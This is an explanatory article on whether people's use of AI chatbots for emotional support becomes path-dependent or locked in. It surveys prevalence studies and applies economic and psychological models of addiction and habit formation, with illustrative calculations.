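# Path dependence and lock-in in how people come to rely on AI

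## What reliance, path dependence and lock-in mean

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose AI systems that people type to in ordinary language. People use them mostly to look things up or get work done, but some of that use turns personal. Suppose a worker asks one for help with a tense email to a colleague. She vents about the colleague as she explains the background, and the reply includes some sympathy along with the draft. She feels understood. A week later, after a quarrel with her sister, she opens the chatbot before she thinks of phoning a friend. Several theories in economics and psychology bear on whether this becomes a lasting habit and whether her friends lose out as a result.

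### How common it is

The figure researchers repeat most often is that about 25% of US users have turned to AI for emotional support. It comes from *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Stade, Tait and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed US adults and found that 24% of them used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for their mental health. Stade and colleagues warn that their sample probably contained too many early adopters of technology, and their conservative correction gives 13 to 17 million people, or 5 to 6% of American adults. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so that is roughly a fifth of users. The 25% figure is therefore about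 right as a share of users but much too high as a share of the population.

Wider definitions of AI companionship give higher estimates of how many people use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) classified 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", but its definition includes people who chat with an AI to amuse themselves. Half of that group, or about 13% of adult internet users, agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 adults surveyed in Britain had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

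The practice looks much rarer when counted by conversation. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning that people came for things like interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. This is one source of the often-quoted figure of about 3%, which is compatible with the 25%. If a quarter of users brought up something emotional in one conversation out of eight, and everyone chatted equally often, the total would be about 3%. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) put the share of conversations seeking personal guidance at roughly 6%, but this doesn't necessarily show growth, because the category includes questions about health, careers and money. Only 12% of the guidance conversations concerned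 relationships.

### Stumbling into it

The tense email example comes from *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that most emotional support from AI comes up by accident in the middle of a task. This differs from the usual picture, in which a lonely person seeks comfort from a companion chatbot such as Replika or Character.AI. The paper compares it to friendship at work: two people collaborate, one mentions something personal, the other responds warmly, and a relationship neither planned begins to form. A chatbot is already open on the screen, whereas human support is often missing when trouble comes, late at night or straight after a fight, and confiding in a person risks embarrassment or judgment.

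Some of this is well supported. Of the British adults who had used AI in these ways, 68% used general-purpose systems and 5% used products designed for companionship, according to Kirk and colleagues. Among the American companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. But these figures don't show whether people planned to use AI this way, since someone can open ChatGPT intending to be comforted. Respondents to the 2025 mental health survey said they had trouble getting treatment, mainly because of cost and insurance, and that chatbots were free and available, which sounds like a deliberate choice. Shi and colleagues base their account of people starting by accident on posts in a Reddit community devoted to AI companionship, whose members are hardly typical users. Anthropic did observe coaching and counseling conversations turning into companionship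 that the user had not sought, but only "occasionally". It seems safest to conclude that many people start by accident and many others on purpose, in proportions that nobody has measured well.

If the only people who got an AI confidant were lonely and wanted one, we could learn little from their later heavy use about the effect of the first conversation. The larger the role of chance in who has that conversation, the more plausible it is that the conversation itself contributed to later heavy use.

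### The terms

Reliance means regularly using AI for something one could do alone or get from another person. The term covers both sensible and harmful use.

Path dependence means that earlier choices or experiences change which option someone chooses later, so the order of events matters. Economists developed the idea to explain why some standards outlive the reasons for them. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track. The engineer George Stephenson built early railways to the width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, 4 feet 8½ inches. More than half of the world's railway routes still use it, although engineers have usually preferred a wider track. Lock-in is path dependence strong enough that a person or population stays with an option after whatever first led them to it has gone, even if another would serve them better. The coal carts are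 long gone, but a railway that changed its track width on its own would cut itself off from its neighbors. That loss is a switching cost, which is anything someone must give up or spend to change options.

Writers on AI use "path dependence" for weaker and stronger claims. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the influence of previous experiences or choices on future choices, which a single return visit could satisfy. The stumbling paper, by the same group, uses a stronger definition, in which early choices lower the perceived cost of the chosen path and raise the threshold for switching to another. This is close to lock-in. The group's most direct evidence is a 28-day trial in which daily personal conversations with ChatGPT moved people's stated preferences toward AI. But the trial compared preferences at the start and end of the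 month, when the daily conversations had only just stopped, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

They also argue that AI's constant availability raises the switching cost of returning to human support. But a friend asleep at two in the morning is equally hard to reach for someone who has confided in a chatbot fifty times and someone who never has, so availability makes AI attractive to both. A switching cost that produces path dependence must come from the person's own past use, for instance because a chatbot has stored their earlier conversations or friends have stopped expecting them to call.

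State dependence means that past use itself causes present use. Selection means that heavy users already differed from other people, so heavy use and its supposed effects occur together without one causing the other. The two are easy to confuse. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 are inclined to confide in AI and take 90% of their troubles to it, while the other 80 take 10%. Using AI doesn't change how likely anyone is to use it again. On the first occasion, 18 of the confiders and 8 of the others turn to AI. On the next, 65% of those 26 people do so again, against 12% of the remaining 74. Past use predicts future use very well here, even though it causes none of it. If a researcher instead randomly chose who talked to an AI first, both groups would turn to it 26% of the time afterward, on average. This is why randomized experiments are especially valuable evidence on this subject.

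Substitution means that AI use replaces human contact. Its opposite, complementarity, means that AI use leaves human contact unchanged or adds to it.

### Locked into what?

People worry about different kinds of lock-in. One is getting stuck with a single product, as when someone stays with ChatGPT because it holds her history and a competitor would have none of it. In the American survey of companion users, nearly half regularly used more than one chatbot, with 31% using two and 16% using three or more.

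She may also switch readily from ChatGPT to Claude and still take every worry to a chatbot first. She is then attached to AI as a category. Her routines and her beliefs about what AI can do for her sustain that attachment, and she keeps both when she changes companies.

Or she may settle into a way of living with less human support. Relational capital is the support a person can draw on from available, trusted and satisfying relationships, and it has to be maintained. If she stops confiding in friends, they may stop confiding in her, and after a few years she may have nobody to go back to even if she tires of chatbots. This is the most serious possibility and the hardest to observe. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the companion users in its survey whom they would rather talk to: 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both similarly. These stated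 preferences are weak evidence of how often they still see their friends.

Substitution matters mainly for this last kind of lock-in. A man who chats with an AI every night but sees his friends as often as ever may be thoroughly attached to the category without anyone else losing out. The kinds of lock-in also need different remedies. A rule that let users take their chat history to a competitor would make it easier to leave one product but would do nothing for a neglected friendship.

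### Why persistence is not lock-in

An effect can last a long time without being lock-in, and a small model makes the difference exact. Economists who study habits often work with a habit stock, S, a running total of past use that fades with time and raises the appeal of present use. Write c for how much a person uses AI in the current period and d for the share of the stock that fades each period. Then

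S(next) = (1 − d)S + c

Let d = 0.3, so that 30% of the stock disappears each period. All the numbers here are illustrative. Because old use fades, the order of use affects the stock even in this simple form. One unit of use in each of two periods, followed by two periods without any, leaves a stock of 0.83, while the same four periods in reverse order leave 1.7.

The long-run outcome depends on how strongly the stock feeds back into use. With a mild, proportional feedback, c = 1 + 0.2S, the person uses one unit regardless of past use, plus a fifth of a unit for each unit of stock. Substituting gives S(next) = 0.9S + 1, which settles at S = 10, where she uses three units a period and three units fade. If a bad month then pushes the stock up to 15, the excess over 10 shrinks by a tenth each period, from 5 to 4.5 to 4.05, and about half of it remains after seven periods. Without feedback, it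 would have halved in two. Past use does cause present use here, and the effect lingers, but she still ends up where she would have been without the bad month.

Now suppose that a little past use barely increases new use, a moderate amount increases it a lot, and the effect then levels off: c = 4S²/(S² + 25). The stock stays constant when fading equals new use, 0.3S = 4S²/(S² + 25). One solution is S = 0. Dividing by S and rearranging gives 0.3S² − 4S + 7.5 = 0, whose solutions are about 2.26 and 11.1. The tipping point is 2.26. A stock that starts below it shrinks toward 0, and one that starts above it settles near 11.1.

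Suppose someone who has never used AI enters a trial in which she uses one unit per period. If the trial stops after three periods, when her stock is 2.19, she gradually returns to using no AI, but if it runs for a fourth, which raises her stock to 2.53, she ends up a heavy user.

| Feedback from past use | Stock when the push ends | After 10 periods | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, c = 1 + 0.2S | 15 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
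| Proportional, c = 1 + 0.2S | 5 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Tipping, c = 4S²/(S² + 25) | 2.19 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Tipping, c = 4S²/(S² + 25) | 2.53 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 10.8 |

Leaving heavy use also takes a push. If the heavy user, whose stock is near 11.1, gives up AI entirely for four periods, her stock falls to 2.66. That is still above the tipping point, so her stock climbs back to about 11.1 once she starts using AI again. If she gives it up for five periods, her stock falls to 1.86, which is below the tipping point, and she doesn't return to heavy use.

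In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) calls a process outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run pattern does. (Page uses "state dependence" differently, for processes in which a finite number of states holds everything relevant about the past.) Proportional feedback gives only outcome dependence, while tipping feedback gives both. Under either kind of feedback, use is still raised a period or two after a push, so a short follow-up cannot tell them apart. Even a second resting point is not enough to establish lock-in as defined above, which also requires showing that she is worse off near 11.1 than at 0.

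### Four views and four questions

On the rational addiction view, the woman with the email foresees that using AI today will make her want it more tomorrow, and she judges that it is worth it. On the learned habit view, repeated relief trains her to use the chatbot without weighing the consequences, and she may keep wanting it after she has mostly stopped liking it. Kirk and colleagues looked for this gap between wanting and liking in trials of deliberately friendly AI. On the increasing returns view, AI becomes more useful to her the more she, or everyone else, has used it, so an early lead can become permanent. On the view that there is little lock-in, she goes back because the help is good, and she will leave when it stops being good or something better turns up.

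These views differ on whether an early experience with AI changes people's later choices when they had that experience by chance rather than inclination. They also differ on whether people keep using AI because they value it or continue after it has stopped being valuable to them, and on why AI would or would not replace time with other people. Finally, they differ on what happens when people stop using AI or lose access to it, in particular whether they go back to living as they did before.

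## The rational addiction view of reliance

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan that takes the future into account. This differs from the common view of addiction as a failure of choice. They applied the theory to work, music, religion and attachment to other people as well as to heroin, so it is reasonable to apply it to chatbots too.

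The rational addiction view has a good deal in its favor. A woman who can't afford a therapist and whose friends are asleep has sensible reasons to confide in a chatbot, and she may see clearly that she will come to rely on it. People also respond to harms that are decades away. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that by 1975, eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, news about the health risks had cut American cigarette consumption per person by 34%. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although young people are supposed to be the least patient.

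### The full price of a conversation

In the model, a person's well-being at any moment depends on her current use of the addictive good (c), the other things she consumes, and the stock of her past use (S). A larger stock makes another unit of use more appealing and, if the addiction is harmful, makes her worse off overall. The full price of each use is therefore the market price plus the money value of the harm it will do later by adding to the stock. She keeps using until the next unit is no longer worth its full price.

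For AI support, c is how much she confides in a chatbot, and S is how much she has come to rely on it. A high stock makes the chatbot more appealing because it holds her history, because turning to it comes easily, and because friends who no longer hear her troubles have stopped asking. The future harm is that those friendships weaken and she loses practice at asking people for help. Human support has burdens too, mostly time, embarrassment and favors owed in return. When these grow, because she moves away or her friends have children, her AI use changes much as it would if the price of AI fell.

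Many chatbots are free, so the future cost makes up most of the full price. Her beliefs about that cost therefore matter more than they would for cigarettes, which are expensive. If she thinks confiding in AI does nothing to her friendships, she faces a full price close to zero. If she thinks it teaches her to put her feelings into words, she may be right to count a future benefit instead. Becker and Murphy apply the same mathematics to beneficial addictions of this kind, and give jogging and religion as examples.

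### When past use raises present use

A larger stock of past use can make further use both more appealing and more harmful, and a person who looks ahead will take both effects into account. Addiction requires adjacent complementarity, the property that more use now raises the desire for use soon after. This holds only when the appeal grows by more than the harm.

The condition takes a few lines to derive. Suppose her stock is one unit higher than it would otherwise have been. This raises the appeal of a conversation today by some amount, a. It also raises the cost, because harm tends to grow faster than the stock does: losing one of five confidants hurts a little, and losing the last one hurts a lot. Let b be how much more harm a unit of stock does when the stock is already one unit higher. The extra unit fades at rate d, so after t periods a fraction e^(−dt) is left. Whatever today's conversation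 adds to the stock fades in the same way. She also discounts the future at rate r. The extra cost of today's conversation is then b × e^(−dt) × e^(−dt) × e^(−rt), added up over all future t, which comes to b/(r + 2d). More past use leads to more present use if

a > b/(r + 2d)

This is Becker and Murphy's condition in simpler notation. It is easier to meet when r is large, so people who care little about the future are more prone to addiction. The same is true when d is large, because a foresighted person worries less about harm that soon fades. So if neglected friendships recover slowly, someone who looks ahead should be warier of relying on AI, and a must be larger to meet the condition.

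A person who meets the condition is potentially addicted, but her use can still settle down. Stability depends on how much use one extra unit of stock brings about. If it is less than d, the share of the stock that fades, a person whom some event has pushed above her usual level drifts back to it. If it is more than d, the stock grows further, and the resting point is unstable. Becker and Murphy show that the resting point is unstable when a(r + 2d) − b is greater than g × d(r + d), where g measures how quickly conversations lose their appeal as she has more of them in the same period.

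With illustrative values of r = 0.3, d = 0.3, b = 0.2 and g = 1, past use begins to raise present use when a passes 0.22, and the resting point becomes unstable when a reaches 0.42.

| Pull of past use (a) | Change in use for one extra unit of stock | What happens to stock above the resting point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.11 | shrinks at a rate of 0.41 a period |
| 0.30 | +0.09 | shrinks at a rate of 0.21 a period |
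| 0.43 | +0.33 | grows at a rate of 0.03 a period |

An unstable resting point is a tipping point. Becker and Murphy assume that the pull of past use weakens as the stock gets large, which keeps use from growing forever and creates a second, stable resting point at a higher level. The result is the same kind of curve as the earlier one, which had its tipping point at 2.26 and its heavy-use level at 11.1. The earlier curve was an assumed rule of behavior, whereas here a person who weighs every consequence ends up with the same pattern.

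### How a temporary event can have lasting effects

A bereavement, a move or a free trial makes AI support more attractive for a while, and that can be enough to carry a person past the tipping point.

A weak push can be enough if it lasts. In the earlier tipping curve, 30% of the stock fades each month. Suppose a woman who has never used AI for support moves to a city where she knows nobody, and loneliness adds 0.3 units a month to whatever use the curve would otherwise produce. On its own, that could never raise her stock above 1. But the feedback adds a little more each month, and after 11 months her stock is 2.13. If she makes friends then, her use gradually falls back to zero. If it takes her 12 months, her stock is 2.40, and she ends up a heavy user even though she has friends.

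Becker and Murphy point out that a person's use during a stressful period also depends on how long she expects the stress to last. If she knows a stressful job posting will end in the summer, she will use a chatbot less in March than if she expected to stay, because the habit would be worth less to her later.

Becker and Murphy's own example of temporary stress causing lasting addiction is the soldier who took to heroin or alcohol in Vietnam. The example is less convincing than they need because, as they acknowledge, most veterans ended their drug addiction after coming home, although many did not and others moved on to alcohol. Even severe stress and one of the most addictive substances known did not produce lasting drug addiction in most of them once their surroundings changed.

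The woman in the new city could be called locked in, because she would be better off if the lonely year had never happened. But given the stock she has, carrying on is her best option, since she would quit if the gains outweighed what she would lose by quitting. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, because unhappiness often led them to start, but argue that they would be even unhappier if someone prevented them from using. On this view, taking the chatbot away would harm her, but she would benefit if friends were easier to reach.

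### What the view predicts

A permanent change in price has a modest effect at first and a larger one later, because the stock takes time to adjust. In the example with a = 0.30, the long-run response is 0.3/0.21, or about 1.4, times the immediate one, and the ratio grows with the strength of the addiction. If her sister moved in next door, the woman might confide in the chatbot almost as often as before for the first month, but much less a year later. A six-week evaluation of a befriending scheme, for example, would then underestimate its long-run effect.

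In this view, people adjust their use before an expected change arrives. If a user learns that her chatbot will start charging in three months, a habit becomes less valuable to her, and she cuts back now. If she expects a hard winter, she uses it more in the autumn. A person who ignores the future would do neither, and this is the main way to tell the two kinds of user apart.

Strong addictions end abruptly. Once the pull of past use is very strong (a above about 0.45 in the example), moderate use stops being a sensible plan near the tipping point. Each conversation makes the next more tempting, so a person who tapers off keeps reviving the desire she is trying to lose. She is better off stopping all at once and accepting a large loss. According to Becker and Murphy, failed attempts to quit are consistent with this, since people may be unsure which way of quitting will suit them and have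 to experiment.

If a good is highly addictive for most people, few of them should use it in small amounts, because light users drift toward zero or heavy use. Becker and Murphy say cigarettes and cocaine follow this pattern, while alcohol consumption is more evenly spread. Confiding in AI looks more like alcohol so far. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, about three quarters of the people who had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year did so less than once a week. That counts against a strong and widespread addiction, but it isn't decisive, because the practice is new and some of those light users may still be moving toward heavy use or quitting.

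### The cigarette test and the milk objection

Economists have tested the theory mostly on cigarettes. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, used cigarette sales and prices in US states from 1955 to 1985. They related each year's sales to those of the previous and following years, using future prices to isolate the part of future smoking that comes from price changes. If smokers look ahead, a price rise next year should reduce smoking this year. Becker, Grossman and Murphy found that it did, and that the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that more addicted smokers responded more to price in the long run, but also that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others. The second finding fits poorly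 with Becker and Murphy's use of young men as evidence of foresight.

But when Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same test to Canadian national data in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, with milk more addictive than cigarettes. National consumption of most goods changes slowly, so each year's figure is close to those for the years before and after. A statistical model that includes next year's consumption will therefore find that it "predicts" this year's, whether or not consumers are looking ahead. Auld and Grootendorst also generated artificial data with no addiction in it and got the same false result whenever consumption was strongly correlated from one year to the next.

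Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, replied that the fault lies in the equation, not the theory. Every rational plan satisfies the usual equation, but so do many consumption paths that are not rational plans, including some that grow without limit. They solved for the rational plan, in which this year's use depends on last year's use and on past, present and future prices, but not on next year's use. With the same Canadian data, all four goods showed strong persistence. Next year's price clearly mattered only for cigarettes, with a coefficient of −0.14 and a standard error of 0.015.

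This is a real improvement, though a few decades of annual figures from one country are weak evidence. The milk coefficient was twice as large with the opposite sign, at 0.285, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. A more serious worry about both versions is that governments may raise taxes where smoking is already declining. Next year's price would then be correlated with this year's smoking even among people who never think about the future.

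Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, showed that the 1994 finding changed sign once they allowed each state its own trend. They also noted that smokers could hardly have known next year's price, since states had enacted only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 as much as a year ahead. For a better test, they looked at the months between the passing of a tax increase and the day it took effect. Sales rose in those months because people hoarded. In California, they went from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a 25-cent tax rise. But smoking itself fell. In birth records from 1989 to 1996, which show how much each mother smoked, an announced price rise of 10% went with a drop of about 1.8% in smoking before the price changed. This result held up when they allowed for state trends. It covers only women who had just had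 a baby, and they may think about the future more than most smokers do, but it is good evidence that some addicted people look ahead.

No well-known study has estimated a model of this kind on people's use of AI. The nearest application is to phones, where *Excessive dependence on mobile social apps* (Kwon et al., 2016) took a rational addiction perspective on social apps. The predictions above therefore apply to AI only by analogy. Chatbots would suit the announcement test quite well, since people can't stockpile conversations the way Californians stockpiled cigarettes. A researcher would need records of personal use in the weeks between a company's announcement of a price rise or usage limit and the day it took effect. If personal conversations fell during those weeks, users would be cutting back because they expected current use to increase their later use. If users instead had more conversations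 before the change, then either past use has only a weak effect on later use or people aren't planning around that effect.

### Learning by trying

Becker and Murphy assume that people know from the start how an addictive habit will affect them. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) drops that assumption. An addictive good harms some people more than others, and people learn how vulnerable they are only by consuming it. They act rationally on their beliefs and update them correctly, but some still become addicted and regret it. The people most likely to become addicted are those who are vulnerable but believe it could not happen to them.

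A simplified case shows how sensible choices can lead to regret. Suppose that leaning on a chatbot through a difficult time is worth 10 to anyone, but does 200 in damage to the one person in ten who lets her friendships lapse as a result. Someone who puts her own risk at 2% expects a harm of 4 and goes ahead, while someone who correctly puts it at 10% expects a harm of 20 and doesn't. If optimists are no more or less vulnerable than anyone else, one in ten of those who go ahead will lose heavily, and by the time she finds out, her stock of past reliance will already have built up.

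This amendment fits AI support better than the original does. The practice is only a few years old, so people cannot draw much on the experience of others, and a fading friendship gives few early signs. The amendment also makes warnings more useful. Becker and Murphy's fully informed addict has nothing to learn from one, but a person who misjudges her own risk could benefit a great deal if the warning told her something about herself and not just about the average user.

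### Present bias

Gruber and Köszegi found evidence that smokers look ahead, but it did not persuade them that smokers plan well. Becker and Murphy assume that people are also consistent over time, so when next month comes, they will still want to follow the plan they made for it today. A present-biased person instead always gives extra weight to the present. Gruber and Köszegi represent this by multiplying all future benefits and costs by a number β below 1, on top of ordinary discounting.

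Suppose a user who spends an evening with the chatbot instead of a friend gains 10 at the time and loses 10.5 later, and she multiplies anything in the future by a β of 0.9. Tonight the later loss weighs only 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45, so she opens the chatbot. When she thinks about an evening next month, the gain is also in the future and weighs only 9, so she plans to call a friend. Next month she faces the same choice as tonight and opens the chatbot. She can repeat this for years, always meaning to change. Becker and Murphy's addict would never use the chatbot at those values, because she would weigh 10 against 10.5 every time. Present bias also makes addiction easier to fall into. In Gruber and Köszegi's version of the model, when β is 0.9, past use needs 10% less pull to raise present use.

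They offer two kinds of evidence from smoking. The first is that many smokers wrongly predict they will quit. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the ones who expected to stop were about as likely to be smoking five years later (74%) as the ones who expected to continue (72%). The second is that people use money to restrict themselves, by betting with friends that they will quit or, in one study, tearing up a dollar bill for each cigarette above a daily limit. A consistent planner would have no reason to do this, since making an option worse doesn't help someone who wasn't going to choose it. Experiments have found similar self-control problems in social media use.

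None of this is proof. Gruber and Köszegi could not distinguish their model from Becker and Murphy's using the tax data, because present-biased smokers also cut back when they see a price rise coming. The two models still imply very different policies. If addicts plan consistently, the only reason to tax cigarettes is the harm smoking does to other people. If they are present-biased, a tax also protects smokers from harming themselves, and Gruber and Köszegi estimate that this reason alone justifies a tax of at least a dollar a pack, even if the bias is mild.

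The same disagreement applies to AI. On Becker and Murphy's account, a woman who says she confides in a chatbot too much hasn't found a way to cut back that is worth the trouble, like a single person who says she wants to marry but hasn't found a worthwhile way to do it. On Gruber and Köszegi's account, she may be describing a mistake she makes every night, and a limit on her use could leave her better off by her own standards.

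### When the temptation alone does harm

In Becker and Murphy's model, offering a person one more option cannot make her worse off, since she can always decline it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show how the option of using AI can make her worse off when resisting temptation takes effort. In their model, which is about junior researchers, the stock that builds up is skill, not past AI use, and only people who do the work themselves acquire it.

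A researcher chooses between a short project, which has an immediate payoff of 1 if it succeeds, and a long one, which has a larger payoff in the next period. While she is unskilled, AI makes success more likely, but she learns nothing by using it. Exercising self-control lowers her utility by the square of the gap between the highest immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff of what she chooses, multiplied by a number for how hard she finds it to resist. Access to AI raises the highest immediate payoff, so it makes choosing anything else harder, including working alone.

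Let her chance of success be 0.4 alone and 0.8 with AI, let the long project be worth 2 in present terms, and let the multiplier be 1. These are her payoffs for working alone:

| Project, done without AI | AI doesn't exist | AI is there but she doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 | 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16 |
| Short | 0.40 | 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24 |

Without AI, she takes on the long project. With AI available, she still does better working alone if she is patient enough, because it makes her skilled. But she now picks the short project, which leaves her worse off than if AI had never been invented. Fudenberg and Levine call this reversal. It depends on self-control getting harder at an increasing rate. If the difficulty rose in proportion to the gap, AI would make both unaided projects worse by the same amount, and she would still choose the long one.

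Less patient researchers use the AI and stay unskilled, either by handing it the long project or by dropping that project for a quick one. But AI can also lead a researcher to become skilled when she otherwise wouldn't. When the long project is worth 4 and the multiplier is 3.6, a researcher without AI gets 1.02 a period by staying unskilled and 1.00 by becoming skilled, because an expert could take a sure payoff at any time and finds it harder to wait. She therefore doesn't learn. With AI available, she can get at most 0.90 while unskilled, so she learns if she is patient. She ends up more skilled but slightly worse off, so AI would look beneficial in a study that measured only skill.

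The model can be applied to personal support if skill means the ability to confide in people, which grows with practice, and the immediate payoff is relief. For someone who has quarreled with her sister, calling to settle it is the long project. She may call, and still find it harder than she did before a chatbot could make her feel better in two minutes. She may also dislike the constant temptation so much that she works at her friendships to escape it. This second possibility is less well supported here than in the original model, because Fudenberg and Levine assume that AI has nothing to offer a researcher who is already skilled, whereas a chatbot at two in the morning can tempt even someone with a dozen close friends.

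## The learned habit view of reliance

In all the models so far, the person thinks about the future, even if she misjudges her own risk or gives the present too much weight. On the learned habit view, she may not think about it at all. She feels better after confiding in the chatbot, so she does it again, without considering what this will do to her friendships in a few years.

### Learning from surprise

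Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a short rule. Let V be the reward a person expects from an option, such as opening the chatbot when she is upset, and let r be the reward she gets. The difference, r − V, is the reward prediction error. After each experience, she moves her expectation part of the way toward what happened:

V(next) = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a person's expectation moves toward each new experience. Suppose the woman with the tense email expects little sympathy from a chatbot, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets 0.8. If α is 0.5, she now expects 0.55. If she expects 0.5 from calling a friend, that one conversation is enough to change what she does the next time she is upset. A second conversation just as good raises her expectation only to 0.675, and once she expects 0.8, further conversations at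 that level don't change it. The first few experiences therefore matter most, which fits experiments in which a single conversation changed people's beliefs about AI.

Brains seem to do something like this. Dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors (Schultz, 2015, *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*). According to *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), people's brains react to feeling liked or understood in much the same way as to material rewards such as food or money.

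### Stored values and worked-out consequences

Once a woman has some experience with a chatbot, she can use either of two methods to decide whether to open it. With model-free control, she repeats what has been rewarding, using only a stored value for each action and no model of how the world works. She opens the chatbot because doing so has usually felt good. With model-based control, she works out what each action would lead to and how much she would like the result. She might then realize that the chatbot will calm her tonight but that she and her sister still won't be speaking on Sunday.

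Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, used this distinction to explain many experiments on rats. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness, and test whether the rats still press. They deliver no food during the test, so the rats can't learn anything new from it. Moderately trained rats press much less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. A stored value for the lever contains no information about which food comes out, so that value stays high after the food becomes less attractive.

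Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, adjust to the change in the food even after extensive training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex fail to adjust even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain can estimate an action's value by working out its consequences or by using stored values, and that it relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time. Working out consequences makes good use of limited experience, but long chains of reasoning are laborious and accumulate errors. Stored values need more experience to become accurate, but using them takes almost no calculation. In their simulations, working out consequences was more reliable early in training, and stored values took over lever pressing later.

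A woman who has confided in a chatbot ten times should therefore still notice if it no longer suits her, whereas after a thousand times she may not. But the rat experiments suggest two limits to this effect. Rats that had long practice at two actions for two different foods kept adjusting, so she is less likely to form a habit if she still takes some of her troubles to friends. Rats also kept adjusting the action closest to the reward, putting their heads into the food tray, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for this less persuasive. A chatbot replies within seconds, so confiding in one is very close to its reward. If the finding carries over to people, she will stay sensitive to whether the replies are any good, but she will be bad at working out the distant consequence that friends she never calls will drift away.

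She may also misjudge whether the chatbot is what helps. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, a person who acts on consequences should respond to changes in both whether an action produces its outcome and how much she wants that outcome. Many upsets pass by morning whatever anyone does. If hers do, the chatbot adds little, but she still feels better after each use, so its stored value stays high.

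Stored values offer another explanation for the broken plans that Gruber and Köszegi attribute to present bias. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* shows that habits can make people reverse their preferences even when they discount the future consistently. Suppose a woman calmly planning tomorrow evening values calling a friend at 6 and using the chatbot at 5. When the evening comes, she is upset, her phone is in her hand, and her stored values also affect her choice. If those are 4 for calling and 8 for the chatbot, and she weighs the two kinds of value equally, calling averages 5 and the chatbot 6.5. An economist who saw only her plans and her choices might conclude that she was present-biased.

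### Repetition and autopilot

Some researchers think that reward isn't what maintains a habit at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, modeled habits as the direct result of repetition. In a simple form of this idea,

H(next) = H + α(a − H)

where H is the strength of the habit and a is 1 if she used the chatbot on this occasion and 0 if she did something else. With α = 0.1, someone who confides in a chatbot on 20 occasions in a row goes from 0 to 0.88, whether or not the conversations helped. This is the habit stock S in another form: H is α times S, with α as the rate of fading. The difference from Becker and Murphy is that she doesn't plan around it.

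Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested this by varying how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. Responses people had made more often in training became stronger habits, and these habits had little to do with the value-based measures of habit used in earlier research. This supports the repetition account, though Nebe and colleagues also stress that habits are extremely hard to produce in a laboratory.

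Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from social media. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) applied a model of how rats adjust their lever pressing to 2,696 Twitter users. The action was how soon a user posted again, and the reward was the number of Likes. The best of the seven models they compared combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at the recent pace. People who posted more often showed more signs of habit, but this doesn't show that posting made them habitual, since people prone to habits may post more. Likes also vary a great deal from one post to the next, while a chatbot's replies are dependably sympathetic.

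The economist Colin Camerer and several colleagues developed the "neural autopilot" model, in which habits form when the reward from a behavior is reliable. As *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits* (Camerer and Li, 2021) describes it, a person keeps track of her "doubt", an average of the size of her recent prediction errors, whether the surprises were pleasant or unpleasant. While doubt is low, she repeats her last choice without comparing it with anything else. When doubt passes a threshold, she looks at her options again. So heavy use doesn't by itself make AI more appealing to her, unlike in Becker and Murphy's theory. A light user whose chatbot never surprises her can be on autopilot too.

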